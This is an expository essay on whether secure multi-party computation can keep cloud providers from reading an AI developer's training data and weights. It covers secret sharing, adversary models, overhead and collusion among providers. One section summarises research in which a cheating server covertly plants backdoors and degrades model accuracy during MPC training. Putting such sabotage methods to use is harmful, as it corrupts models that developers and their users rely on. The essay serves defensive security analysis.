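# Can secure multi-party computation stop cloud providers from seeing the AI training they run, and at what cost?

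## What a compute provider can see, and what MPC promises

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several computers compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs. Cryptographers developed it in the 1980s for people who want a joint result but do not trust one another with their data. In 2008, for example, Danish sugar beet growers used it to set a price for production contracts without disclosing their bids. In machine learning, MPC would let a group of machines train a model without any single machine being able to read the model or its training data.

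MPC would be useful to an organisation that trains a large AI model (the developer) on chips that another company (the compute provider) owns and runs. Whoever runs a machine can ordinarily read the data it is processing. If MPC worked at the scale of a large training run, the provider could do the computing without learning anything about the contents of the data or the finished model.

### Training on someone else's chips

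Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues noted in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that developers often rent data centres of that size because they cost so much to build. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents on a very large scale. The Information described a scramble for capacity from SpaceX, Google and others in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic also listed Amazon and Microsoft among its suppliers, and wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA hardware.

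Some of these compute providers compete with their customers. Google makes the Gemini models. SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, as Axios reported in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The SpaceX deal is a better example of the conflict of interest than of a hosted training run, because Anthropic uses the Colossus 1 site for inference (running a finished model to answer users), as Tom's Hardware reported in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

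A developer that rents a cluster to train a model has to put its training data on the cluster, along with the code that defines the model and the training method. The cluster also holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of which the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion. During the run, the machines compute gradients, which are the corrections to apply to the weights, and periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can restart after a crash. RAND, an American research institute, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, because a thief who copies them gets the product of all the spending on data, algorithms and computing.

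### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle, called the training step, many times. For example, suppose a toy model multiplies its input by a single weight, which is currently 2. The training data pair the input 3 with the correct answer 5.

1. The forward pass runs the input through the model: 2 × 3 = 6.
2. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. With the squared error as the measure, it is (6 − 5)² = 1.
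3. The backward pass works out the gradient, the rate at which the loss grows as the weight grows: 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6.
4. The weight update moves the weight a small step the other way. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94.

The next forward pass gives 5.82, a little closer to 5. A large language model goes through the same four stages, but with batches of text instead of the number 3 and with its weights arranged in big tables, so most of the work is multiplication and addition. The rest are nonlinear operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities.

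All the numbers in the example pass through the machine's memory, and they can be used to infer one another. The gradient is twice the error times the input. In a toy model with two inputs and two weights, the two gradients are therefore in the same ratio as the two inputs, so someone who saw only the gradients would learn something about the training example. Someone with copies of the weights from before and after the update could subtract one from the other, divide by the step size and recover the gradient. Large batches and more elaborate update rules make these relations less exact, but hiding the training data is still not enough if the rest of the calculation is readable.

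### Why ordinary encryption leaves the run readable

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (being worked on by a processor), as defined in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Encryption protects data well in the first two states. A developer can encrypt its training set before uploading it, each checkpoint before it is written to disk, and the traffic between its offices and the data centre. Someone who steals a disk or taps the cable then cannot read the data.

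None of this helps once the run starts. The chip has to multiply weights by inputs, and with ordinary encryption the product of two encrypted numbers is meaningless. The machine therefore decrypts them first, which puts both the key and the data within reach of whoever controls the machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains that the arithmetic in inference needs direct access to the values, and hence full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Training includes the same forward pass and adds a backward pass and an update, so it needs at least as much access. A personal blog post, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1, draws the same conclusion about training specifically. The weights stay exposed for the whole run because they are in use throughout.

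Several people and programs could read the data. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists the machine's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), system administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds storage, network and support staff with privileged access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even a provider that bars its operators from logging in to a customer's machines typically still has a control plane, a set of administrative tools that let staff shut down, reconfigure or duplicate a machine.

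A snooper could also find the weights easily. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models that run on shared hardware, common software such as PyTorch keeps the weights in large unbroken stretches of memory and reads them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* treats training as the safer phase on the grounds that it happens on tightly controlled infrastructure, but when a developer rents, the provider controls that infrastructure.

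Heim and colleagues interviewed compute providers and found that providers typically cannot retain or inspect customers' code and data "by design", though the providers make those design choices themselves. They proposed that providers help governments oversee large training runs mainly with billing and hardware records. Habryka, in the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute provider, because the provider's executives could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A commenter defending Anthropic's position replied that this threat lay outside the company's security policy and that executives were unlikely to approve stealing the weights. That may well be right, but cryptography is attractive because it could remove the need to judge people's motives.

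### Splitting a number into shares

MPC protects data in use. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) explains the standard MPC must meet by describing an imaginary outsider whom everyone trusts. The participants, called parties, give this outsider their inputs, and the outsider computes the result and gives it to whoever is entitled to it. An MPC protocol must deliver the same result without the outsider, and each party must learn nothing beyond its own input and output.

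Textbook cases of MPC usually involve several data owners, such as hospitals that want to study their patients jointly. In a rented training run, one developer owns all the inputs and wants all the output. The parties only do the computation, so they should learn nothing about the inputs or the output.

The simplest tool for this is additive secret sharing. *Privacy-Preserving Fully Distributed Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) describes the general method, which splits a secret among n parties by picking n − 1 numbers at random and then choosing the last number so that all n add up to the secret. The addition wraps around at a fixed limit, called the modulus, as hours do on a clock.

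For example, in arithmetic modulo 100, only the numbers 0 to 99 exist, and 142 counts as 42. To share the number 42 among three machines, the developer draws two shares at random, 17 and 88, and computes the third as 42 − 17 − 88 = −63, which wraps around to 37. It then shares a second number, 25, the same way with fresh random draws.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C | Total | After wrapping |
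|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 42 | 17 | 88 | 37 | 142 | 42 |
| Shares of 25 | 60 | 9 | 56 | 125 | 25 |
| Each machine adds its two shares | 77 | 97 | 93 | 267 | 67 |

Suppose machines A and B pool their shares of the first number, 17 and 88. These add up to 105, or 5 after wrapping. If C's share is 0, the secret is 5; if it is 1, the secret is 6; and so on through all hundred possibilities. A and B cannot narrow these down, because the developer drew 17 and 88 without reference to the secret. A and C cannot either. C's share, 37, depends on the secret, but it depends equally on B's share, which could have been any number, so any secret could have produced 37. More computing power would not help either pair, because their shares fit every possible secret equally well, provided the developer's random draws really are random.

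The wrapping makes the hiding complete. If the developer subtracted a random number between 0 and 99 from the secret without wrapping, anyone who saw a result of 80 on one machine could tell that the secret was at least 80. Real systems use a modulus far larger than 100 so that the results of calculations don't wrap around by accident.

The last row of the table shows that machines can compute on shares as well as store them. Each machine adds the two shares it holds and sends nothing to the others, and the three results are valid shares of 67, which is 42 + 25. No machine has seen 42, 25 or 67. The machines can also multiply by a number that everyone may know. If each machine doubles its share of 42, they hold 34, 76 and 74, which add up to 184, or 84 after wrapping. The weight update in a training step subtracts a known multiple of the gradient from the weight, so, leaving aside the rounding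 of fractions, the machines can do it on shares with little computation and no communication.

The forward and backward passes are harder because they multiply secret numbers by other secret numbers. Working out 42 × 25 involves terms such as 17 × 9, but machine A has the 17 and machine B has the 9. For every such product, the machines have to exchange messages that reveal nothing about the secret numbers. *TL++* (2026), a paper on training across several organisations, explains that computing nonlinear operations exactly requires additional protocols, such as those for comparing two secret numbers.

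### Where the field came from

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Andrew Yao posed the founding problem of MPC, which is how two millionaires can find out who is richer without disclosing their fortunes. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson extended the idea from two parties to many in *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987). In the two-party version of their protocol that Block (2026) teaches in the lecture *The GMW Protocol*, the parties hold additive shares of every intermediate value, as the machines in the table do. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson followed in 1988 with a protocol for any calculation built from additions and multiplications. Its key idea, as Block summarizes it in *The BGW Protocol* (2026), is to run the earlier scheme on Shamir shares, which are points on a random curve, so that a set number of them is enough to recover the secret even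 if the rest are missing. These results imply that machines could in principle train a neural network on shares, because a training step is a finite calculation. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, describe MPC as a theoretical curiosity in the 1980s that has since become a tool for building real systems.

### Three things that have to hold

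Every security proof in MPC rests on assumptions about how the parties behave. Many of the faster protocols assume an "honest but curious" adversary, which follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. *SpliTEE* (2026), a paper on private use of language models, makes this assumption about a provider's chips, so they are taken to carry out every computation as specified while the provider watches. A real cloud company may or may not fit this assumption. Its contracts and reputation give it reasons to follow the protocol, but its physical control of the hardware could let it deviate.

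The guarantee in *TL++* holds only if the two holders of shares do not collude, and the same is true of all three machines in the example above. If a single provider owns machines A, B and C, it can add 17, 88 and 37 just as the developer can. Somebody independent of the provider therefore has to hold at least one share of every value and run enough hardware to keep up with the training.

De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) ran extensive experiments on MPC protocols and named high overhead as one of the main reasons so few real applications use them. The usual measure is the overhead factor, which is the time a job takes under protection divided by the time it takes in plaintext, meaning on machines that hold the data and weights in readable form. At an overhead factor of 100, a training run that takes three months in plaintext would take 25 years.

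## The honest-but-curious assumption, and whether a cloud provider fits it

Much of the research on training under MPC assumes that every party is honest but curious, usually because protocols built on that assumption have lower overheads than protocols that also resist cheating. *LRD-MPC* (2026), a paper on running finished models under MPC, adopts the assumption for this reason. The lower overheads give developers a reason to hope that compute providers fit the assumption, but they are not evidence that providers do.

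### What the definition promises

"The provider learns nothing" is hard to define mathematically, because the provider may already know a good deal, such as that the training data are mostly English text. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains how cryptographers handle this. They ask whether a program, called the simulator, could forge a convincing record of everything a party saw during the protocol, given only that party's own input and output. If it could, the party learned nothing from the real record that it could not have worked out from its input and output alone.

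Suppose two parties hold inputs x and y and want to compute f(x, y). The first party should receive f₁(x, y), its part of the output. A protocol for this is secure against an honest-but-curious first party if there is a simulator S₁ that satisfies the condition below for all inputs. A matching condition must hold for the second party.

(S₁(x, f₁(x, y)), f(x, y)) ≈ (view₁(x, y), output(x, y))

- view₁ is the real record. It consists of the party's input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received.
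- S₁ is an efficient program that gets x and f₁(x, y) but never y.
- The sign ≈ stands for computational indistinguishability, which means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart except with a negligible advantage. "Negligible" has an exact meaning too. As the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the keys) grows, the advantage must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of that kind.
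- f(x, y) and output(x, y) are the results that all the parties receive, in the ideal calculation and in the real run.

The results appear on both sides because some calculations involve chance, including training, which usually starts from random weights. Under a flawed protocol, one party might pick the starting weights and be able to read them. A simulator could forge that party's record by picking random weights, and the forgery would pass a test of the record alone. But the finished model was trained from the real starting weights, so a test of the record and the result together could detect the forgery. The protocol therefore correctly fails the definition.

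In the earlier example, machine A held 17 as its share of 42. When the machines multiply, A also receives messages, but the sender first adds a random number that A does not know. A simulator for A can draw random numbers between 0 and 99, and nobody could tell them from the real ones. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021), a system for private training on graphics chips, generates many of these random numbers from short keys to save communication. The simulation is then no longer perfect, but telling it from the real record would require breaking the random number generator.

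Tan and colleagues state the definition for three parties, one of which may be corrupt (controlled by the adversary). The parties start with shares of the dataset and end with shares of the trained model, and no single party learns anything about either the dataset or the model. They suggest that three independent cloud providers could serve as the parties, which is close to the situation of a developer that rents its chips.

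### What the definition leaves out

The guarantee covers only parties that follow the protocol. Lindell calls this "a very weak adversary model", because a party that merely picks its random numbers non-randomly may be able to break some protocols completely. He considers the model adequate when the participants essentially trust each other and want to be sure that no record of their inputs exists elsewhere.

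The definition allows a party that follows the protocol to learn whatever it can infer from its own output. A provider that receives only a random-looking share of the weights can infer nothing from it, but it could learn something if it later gets to use the finished model, for instance because the developer sells access. The parties must know which program to run and how long the inputs are, so the definition does not require hiding the model's architecture or the size of the dataset. It also does not cover parties that pool their shares. The standard version assumes that the adversary chooses which party to control before the protocol starts and does not change that choice.

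### Adversaries that cheat

An active adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. Security against it is again defined using an imaginary ideal world in which a trusted outsider does the calculation. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* allows the adversary in this world to give the outsider a false input. The adversary also gets its own result first and may then tell the outsider to withhold everyone else's. A protocol is actively secure if a cheating party can do no more harm than it could in this ideal world. A provider could therefore still stop an actively secure training run, though it could also do so by switching off the machines.

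In the same paper, from 2007, Aumann and Lindell proposed a category between the honest-but-curious adversary and the active one. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught, which they thought was true of many companies and political institutions. Protocols for this case have a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. A party that takes the risk may still succeed and obtain the others' secrets.

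Their own two-party protocol uses spot checks. One party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check whether it is correct, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten copies give ε = 9/10. In the weakest variant, the two-copy version needs only twice the work of the honest-but-curious protocol it builds on.

As a rough model, suppose a provider gains G if it cheats undetected, and gains nothing and loses L if the developer finds out. At ε = 9/10, the provider gains on average by cheating only if G is more than nine times L. At ε = 1/2, G only has to exceed L. A protocol designed for honest-but-curious parties contains no checks, so it guarantees no chance of detection, and the deterrent depends on somebody noticing the cheating in another way.

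### The case for trusting the provider, and four tests of it

Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, justify the honest-but-curious assumption with an argument that would also fit a cloud company. They argue that, for the distinct organisations that run the servers, the reputational and legal consequences of deviating from the protocol outweigh the potential gain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, likewise write that large cloud providers have strong incentives to avoid behaviour that could harm their reputation.

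This is a serious argument. A provider that tampered with a customer's training run would be breaking its contract and could lose other customers. SpaceX, for example, would risk its monthly payments from Anthropic. But the argument assumes that whoever decides to cheat bears the consequences, and that the customer would find out.

An employee who copies a machine's memory bears little of the company's loss, and the customer may never find out, so these risks may not deter the theft. MPC still protects well against it, because the machine has followed the protocol and the employee gets only one party's view, which looks like random numbers. The honest-but-curious assumption is about how the machines behave, so it can hold even when people with access to them steal data. It fails if the employee can also change the software that the party runs, as some administrators probably could.

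A provider under a secret court order to hand over what it stores is in a similar position, because it holds only shares. An order to alter the software would be worse, because the contract would offer little protection and secrecy would spare the provider most of the damage to its reputation. Whether a court could compel such a change depends on the country, but a developer worried about governments cannot rely on commercial incentives to prevent it.

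Hackers don't care about the reputation of the company they have broken into. If they only copy data, they get no more than the thieving employee. If they take control of the machines, they can run any code they like, which makes them an active adversary even though the company itself is behaving honestly. A training run that lasts months also gives them time to break into more than one party. They could copy one party's saved shares in January and another's in March, and if enough of these belong to the same checkpoint, they can add them up and read the weights. The standard definition does not cover this, because it assumes the adversary chooses which party to corrupt once, at the start.

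The last case is a provider that competes with its customer and would like to read the weights. Honest-but-curious security prevents that as long as the provider follows the protocol. But the provider might also want the customer's model to turn out slightly worse, and it could sabotage the training without reading anything. The company that decides to cheat would bear the consequences here, so the first premise holds, and whether the assumption fits depends on whether the customer would find out. Aumann and Lindell warned against assuming that it would, because cheating may be detectable in principle while the honest parties have no practical way to detect it.

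### An experiment on undetected cheating

*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri et al., 2025) tests the second premise. In the paper's main setting, clients split their data into shares and send them to a group of servers, which train a model with a protocol designed for honest-but-curious parties. One server cheats. In nearly all such protocols, it can add an error of its choice to the result of a multiplication, but it has to choose the error without seeing the data or the weights.

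Jagielski and colleagues trained small models: logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, and two-layer neural networks. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and three standard collections of records, Census, Purchase and Texas. For these three, they used 20,000 records for training and gave the attacker another 20,000 to practise on. They simulated the MPC protocol in plaintext on a single graphics chip instead of running it, and injected the errors where a cheating server could have put them. They also used floating-point numbers instead of the fixed-point numbers of real MPC systems, but did not expect this to matter much.

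Attacks on the integrity of the model worked well. One kind planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give the answer the attacker chose. In logistic regression the backdoors worked almost every time, and accuracy on normal test data fell by at most 2.3 percentage points on average. In the neural networks the success rate was also very high, and accuracy fell by at most 4 points. Another attack made a model less accurate for one group of people. In a simulation with census data from five American states, it reduced a neural network's accuracy by 7.2 points for California and by 2.7 points for the other states.

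The privacy attacks had more mixed results. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Jagielski and colleagues measured the share of true members the attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a thousand. Cheating during training raised this share from 0.8% to 46.6% for the neural network trained on the Texas data, and from 0.2% to 2.3% for the one trained on Fashion-MNIST. It lowered accuracy by 0 to 2 points on Fashion-MNIST, but by an average of 8 points for neural networks on the Purchase data, a drop that a developer might well notice.

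They also reconstructed whole training images, with an average error per pixel of 1.7% of the full range for logistic regression and 3.6% for neural networks. This attack reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten kinds of clothing, so any developer would see at once that something had gone wrong.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that a party can cheat with essentially no risk of detection. They measure detection by accuracy on test data, so their claim is strongest for the backdoors and doesn't apply to the reconstructed images. A developer that had good forecasts from smaller runs, or that tested specifically for backdoors, might be better at detecting cheating than they assume. But a model can come out two points below expectations for many innocent reasons, so a developer that noticed the gap might not suspect cheating.

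The results apply only partly to a rented training run. The privacy attacks need access to the finished model, because membership inference uses its predictions and reconstruction uses its weights. A provider that holds only its own shares has neither, unless the developer later publishes the weights or lets the provider query the model. The provider can plant a flaw without that access, so a developer that rents from a competitor has more reason to worry about sabotage than about leaks.

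Jagielski and colleagues expect their attacks to work on larger models too, but this is uncertain because the backdoor attack on neural networks relied on a simple two-layer structure, and a large language model has dozens of layers. Still, cheating was often not visible in these experiments, and the argument for trusting providers depends on it being visible.

They considered two defences that would add little computation. One is to protect only the softmax step at the end of the forward pass against active cheating. That step takes less than one percent of the computing time in the training system that *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2021) describes, and protecting it would stop the membership inference attack and several others. Backdoors would need a different defence, because they involve tampering with multiplications throughout the backward pass.

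The second idea is therefore to spot-check multiplications. One of the attacks on Fashion-MNIST altered about 1.5 million multiplications, so checking a random one in 50,000 would catch about 30 altered ones on average and almost certainly expose the attack. But Jagielski and colleagues do not know how to build such a protocol without either losing the savings or letting the attacker know in advance which multiplications are safe to alter. They also think an attack could succeed with far fewer altered multiplications.

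### Detecting every deviation

Actively secure protocols prevent all of these attacks. *FALCON* (2020) provided one for training neural networks with three parties, one of which may cheat. A common method is to authenticate the shares, as *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala, 2026) explains. Every secret number gets a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key. The parties hold shares of the number, the tag and the key, so none of them can read any of the three.

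For example, suppose the modulus is 101 and the key is 7. The simplest form of the check needs a prime modulus, so 100 would not work. The tag of 42 is 42 × 7 = 294, which wraps around to 92. If a cheating party adds 1 to its share, the secret number becomes 43, and the correct tag becomes 99. To escape detection, the party would have to add exactly 7 to its share of the tag. It doesn't know the key, so it can only guess, with about a one in a hundred chance of being right. Wang and colleagues use 64-bit keys, which make a lucky guess practically impossible.

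Adding the tags of two numbers gives the tag of their sum. Multiplication takes more work because it uses up random numbers that the parties prepared in advance. These need tags as well, so that if someone slips an error into a product, the product no longer matches its tag. When the parties put a number back together, they check it against its tag and abort if the two don't match, so sabotage visibly interrupts the computation instead of going unnoticed.

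The overhead comes mainly from preprocessing, but also from storing, updating and checking the tags. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) compares several protocols on the modest job of combining the results of models that vehicles have trained locally. The honest-but-curious protocols finished within about 30 seconds. A protocol that stays secure even if most of the parties cheat generated more than 285 GB of preprocessing data. A protocol that tolerates cheating only by a minority had moderate overhead.

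For neural network training, the measured difference in time between actively secure and honest-but-curious protocols can be fairly small. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020) describes an actively secure protocol that took about twice as long as existing honest-but-curious schemes on a local network, and about 2.5 times as long on a slower long-distance network. The schemes also differ in ways other than security, so these ratios do not isolate the time added by the security checks.

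A cleaner comparison, which ran the same job both ways, gave a higher ratio. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) is about checking whether small changes to an input can alter a trained network's answer. With general-purpose two-party software, active security raised the running time, excluding preprocessing, from 183 to 586 seconds, a factor of 3.2, and the data sent from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. The best available honest-but-curious program, specialised for this task, did the same job in 4.3 seconds, so the actively secure version was about 136 times slower. A specialised actively secure program might close much of that gap, but nobody had built one for this task.

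That job is not training, so a factor of 2 to 2.5 is still the most relevant estimate, though it is probably optimistic. Any such factor multiplies the overhead MPC already has. If a three-month training run takes 25 years under an honest-but-curious protocol, as in the earlier illustration, a factor of 2 would make it 50 years and a factor of 3.2 would make it 80.

Wang and colleagues' SecDVA, from November 2026, shows how far the most recent actively secure work has come with transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. The system lets a buyer estimate how much a seller's data would improve the buyer's model before paying for it, and both sides may try to cheat. Full training under MPC would be impractical, so SecDVA approximates its effect with a simpler formula, and only for the last attention layer of a small image model. The calculation still took 8,572 seconds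 (almost two and a half hours) and 6,674 GB of communication, though it ran on a single processor thread and could be sped up. Wang and colleagues compared SecDVA only with another actively secure system, not an honest-but-curious one, so we can't calculate from these figures how much time and communication active security adds.

SecDVA also saves time by having a third party, called the dealer, prepare the random numbers. The protocol does not guard against a dealer that cheats. Wang and colleagues assume that the dealer is honest but curious and does not collude with the buyer or the seller. They list a large cloud provider as one candidate for the role.

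## Who the parties would have to be

Actively secure protocols detect a party that tampers with the computation, but they can't detect a company that combines enough shares on a separate machine to reconstruct the data, because it can do so while sending only correct messages. Preventing the provider from seeing the training therefore depends on who holds the other shares.

### How many parties have to collude

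A protocol's corruption threshold is the largest number of parties that can pool what they know without learning the secrets. In the earlier example, where three machines held 17, 88 and 37 as shares of 42, the threshold was two, so that protocol tolerates a dishonest majority. An honest-majority protocol is safe only while fewer than half of the parties collude.

Many machine learning systems rely on an honest majority because it makes multiplication easier. Tan and colleagues give each of three parties two of the three shares. In the example, A would hold 17 and 88, B would hold 88 and 37, and C would hold 37 and 17. A single party lacks one share and learns nothing, but any two parties together have all three. In return, whenever two shares must be multiplied, some party already holds both.

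With only two parties, an honest majority is impossible because one corrupt party is half of them. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares methods for private machine learning in this two-party setting. Some protocols use four parties. *MPClan* (2022) cites one called Tetrad, which covers both training and inference and withstands active cheating by one party.

| Setting | Example | Corruption threshold | Colluding parties that can read the secrets |
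|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, one share each | Huang and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| Three parties, one share each | The shares 17, 88 and 37 | 2 | 3 |
| Three parties, two shares each | Tan and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| Four parties, honest majority | Tetrad | 1 | 2 |

Adding parties does not always make the secrets safer. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each provider, independently of the others. With two parties, the attacker has a 0.01% chance of reading the secrets. With three, the chance falls to 0.0001% if each party holds one of the three shares, but rises to about 0.03% if each holds two, because breaking into any of the three possible pairs of providers is then enough.

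These small numbers hold only if breaches at different providers are independent. If there is a 1% chance that a single flaw lets an attacker into every provider at once, the attacker's chance of success is at least 1% in all three settings.

### Why the developer cannot simply be the second party

The obvious arrangement is a two-party protocol in which the provider holds one share of everything and the developer holds the other, because the developer would never collude against itself. It wouldn't matter who owns the provider or who has broken into it. The argument against this arrangement follows.

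1. A share is at least as large as the number it hides. A share of 42 modulo 100 is itself a number from 0 to 99, and a share of a table of a billion weights is another table with a billion entries. Tan and colleagues use 64 bits for each entry, while plaintext training commonly uses 16 or fewer.
2. Each party does the arithmetic on its own shares. For every multiplication of two secret tables, a party in Tan and colleagues' system multiplies three pairs of share-sized tables. Graphics chips lack fast routines for multiplying tables of 64-bit whole numbers, so the system breaks each of the three down into ten smaller multiplications.
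3. The parties have to wait for one another's messages, so a party with a tenth of the necessary computing power would slow the whole run to its own pace.
4. The developer would therefore need at least as much computing power as the plaintext run takes.
5. The developer rents chips because it does not have that much.

Large developers often own some chips, but a developer with enough chips to keep up its side of the protocol could use them to train the model in plaintext, which would be faster and would not require a provider. The same is true of a developer that owns half the chips it wants, because its half of the MPC work alone is bigger than the whole plaintext job.

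### Giving the developer a smaller job

The argument assumes that both parties do similar work, but some protocols don't require this. In SecDVA, for example, the developer could act as the dealer and prepare the random numbers ahead of time on slower machines.

The dealer's job is also substantial. For each multiplication of two secret tables, the usual method needs two random tables of the same sizes and their product, which the dealer must compute. Over a whole training run, the dealer would do about as many multiplications as plaintext training. Nonlinear operations can add more work. Huang and colleagues tested a type of protocol that handles them with single-use keys, and found that generating and distributing gigabytes of keys dominated its overhead. Their tests covered only running trained models, none with more than 110 million weights.

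The dealer also holds no share of the data. The computing parties together hold all the shares, so they would still have to be independent of each other, and the developer would still have to find a second provider.

A more promising idea is to give the provider nearly all the work. *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) describes how a client can have a single untrusted server multiply secret tables. Because there is only one server, it has nobody to collude with. Suppose the developer wants to multiply 4 by 5 in arithmetic modulo 100. It adds a random mask to each number, 31 to the first and 52 to the second, and sends the provider 35 and 57. The provider multiplies them to get 1,995, which wraps to 95, and returns 95. The developer then subtracts 4 × 52, which wraps to 8, and 31 × 57, which wraps to 67, leaving 20.

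This is pointless for single numbers because the developer does two multiplications to avoid one. It can save work with large tables if the masks look random to the server but have a hidden structure that lets the developer multiply by them quickly. Braverman and Newman make a mask by mixing the columns of a public random table in secret proportions and then altering a few entries at random. Under the standard learning parity with noise assumption, no efficient test can distinguish such a mask from a truly random table.

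Multiplying an n-by-n table by a list of n numbers normally takes about n² operations. After some initial work, the client needs only about n^(1+ε) operations, where ε is below 1, and the server does little more work than it would in plaintext. The paper is theoretical and reports no running times.

In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) measured a related method. For a table with 16,384 rows and columns, the client spent 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds when it did the multiplication itself. If that ratio carried over to training, a developer would need about 5% of the computing power it now rents.

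It probably would not carry over so neatly. Maverick runs finished models with public weights and hides only the user's text. The client does all the nonlinear operations and exchanges messages with the server for each multiplication (or small group of them), so the two need a very fast connection. Merbaum and colleagues therefore suggest putting a trusted chip in the same data centre as the untrusted ones. The trusted chip could, for instance, be protected by confidential computing, which isolates a workload in hardware so that the machine's operator should be unable to read it. The developer would then still be relying on a chip in the provider's building.

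A similar system, MOSAIC, also hides the weights, but Merbaum and colleagues describe a setup with one trusted chip for every three untrusted ones. At that ratio, a developer with a large training run would need thousands of trusted chips. Neither system supports training, which adds a backward pass and changes the weights at every step.

The client can do less computation if the developer accepts weaker privacy. In *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026) use masks that are the product of a tall, thin table and a short, wide one. The width r of the thin table determines both how much the client computes and how well the data is hidden. With r = 10, the client needs about 7 billion multiplications instead of a trillion to multiply two tables that each have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. If the entries are random zeros and ones, the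 server's chance of guessing any one of them correctly is below 50.05%, even with unlimited computing power.

But weights and text are not random, and the server can rule out every original that differs from the masked table by more than such a mask could produce. If it knows enough about the data to rule out all but one of the rest, it has found the secret. Cohen and colleagues also prove that masks of this kind cannot give useful differential privacy, a standard guarantee that changing one entry barely affects what the server sees.

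These shortcuts only apply to multiplying tables. For calculations in general, *Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015) noted that fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) was the only method then known to let one of two parties do much less work than the calculation itself requires. The argument against the developer as second party therefore holds for ordinary secret sharing. The single-server methods may eventually avoid this problem, but these papers do not demonstrate that for training. Until somebody does, a developer that wants MPC needs two or more independent companies, each with at least as much computing power as the plaintext run takes.

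### Why rival providers might keep their shares to themselves

Competition may discourage the providers from colluding. *MORSE* (2024), a paper on computing with two cloud servers, argues that a provider that shows its shares to a rival gives that rival evidence of its own data leak. The rival could then use privacy law to have the provider penalised and take its customers.

This makes it risky to propose collusion, but the argument is less convincing once two providers have agreed to collude. If both have leaked their shares, each can ruin the other, so both have good reason to keep quiet. The argument also assumes that the rival would rather win customers than read the model, which may not hold if the secret is the weights of a leading AI system and both providers build AI systems of their own.

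*Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on using decision trees privately, suggests placing the model on two clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, without telling either about the other. This secrecy is possible because the two servers never exchange messages. During MPC training they would exchange messages constantly, so each provider could probably identify the other. The paper also mentions schemes from game theory that make collusion unprofitable.

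*Cryptε* (2019), a system for private statistics, lists three ways to keep the servers from colluding: strict contracts, hardware isolation and a trusted mediator who watches the traffic between them. Contracts are the easiest to arrange. A mediator could see only the monitored connection, so two companies that wanted to swap secret shares could carry them out on disks.

### When the parties are less separate than they look

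These deterrents address a deal between two companies. The shares can also end up in one place without any deal, because the parties have something in common.

If the three parties are virtual machines at one provider, the provider's hypervisor can read the memory of all three. Non-collusion then rests only on the provider's promise not to look, the same promise the developer would rely on if it trained in plaintext. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) say in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* that such a deployment does not truly distribute trust, since one malicious employee could see every party's memory. They add that parties willing to trust a single cloud could let it run the whole computation without MPC. The arrangement does protect against a hacker who gets into only one of the virtual machines.

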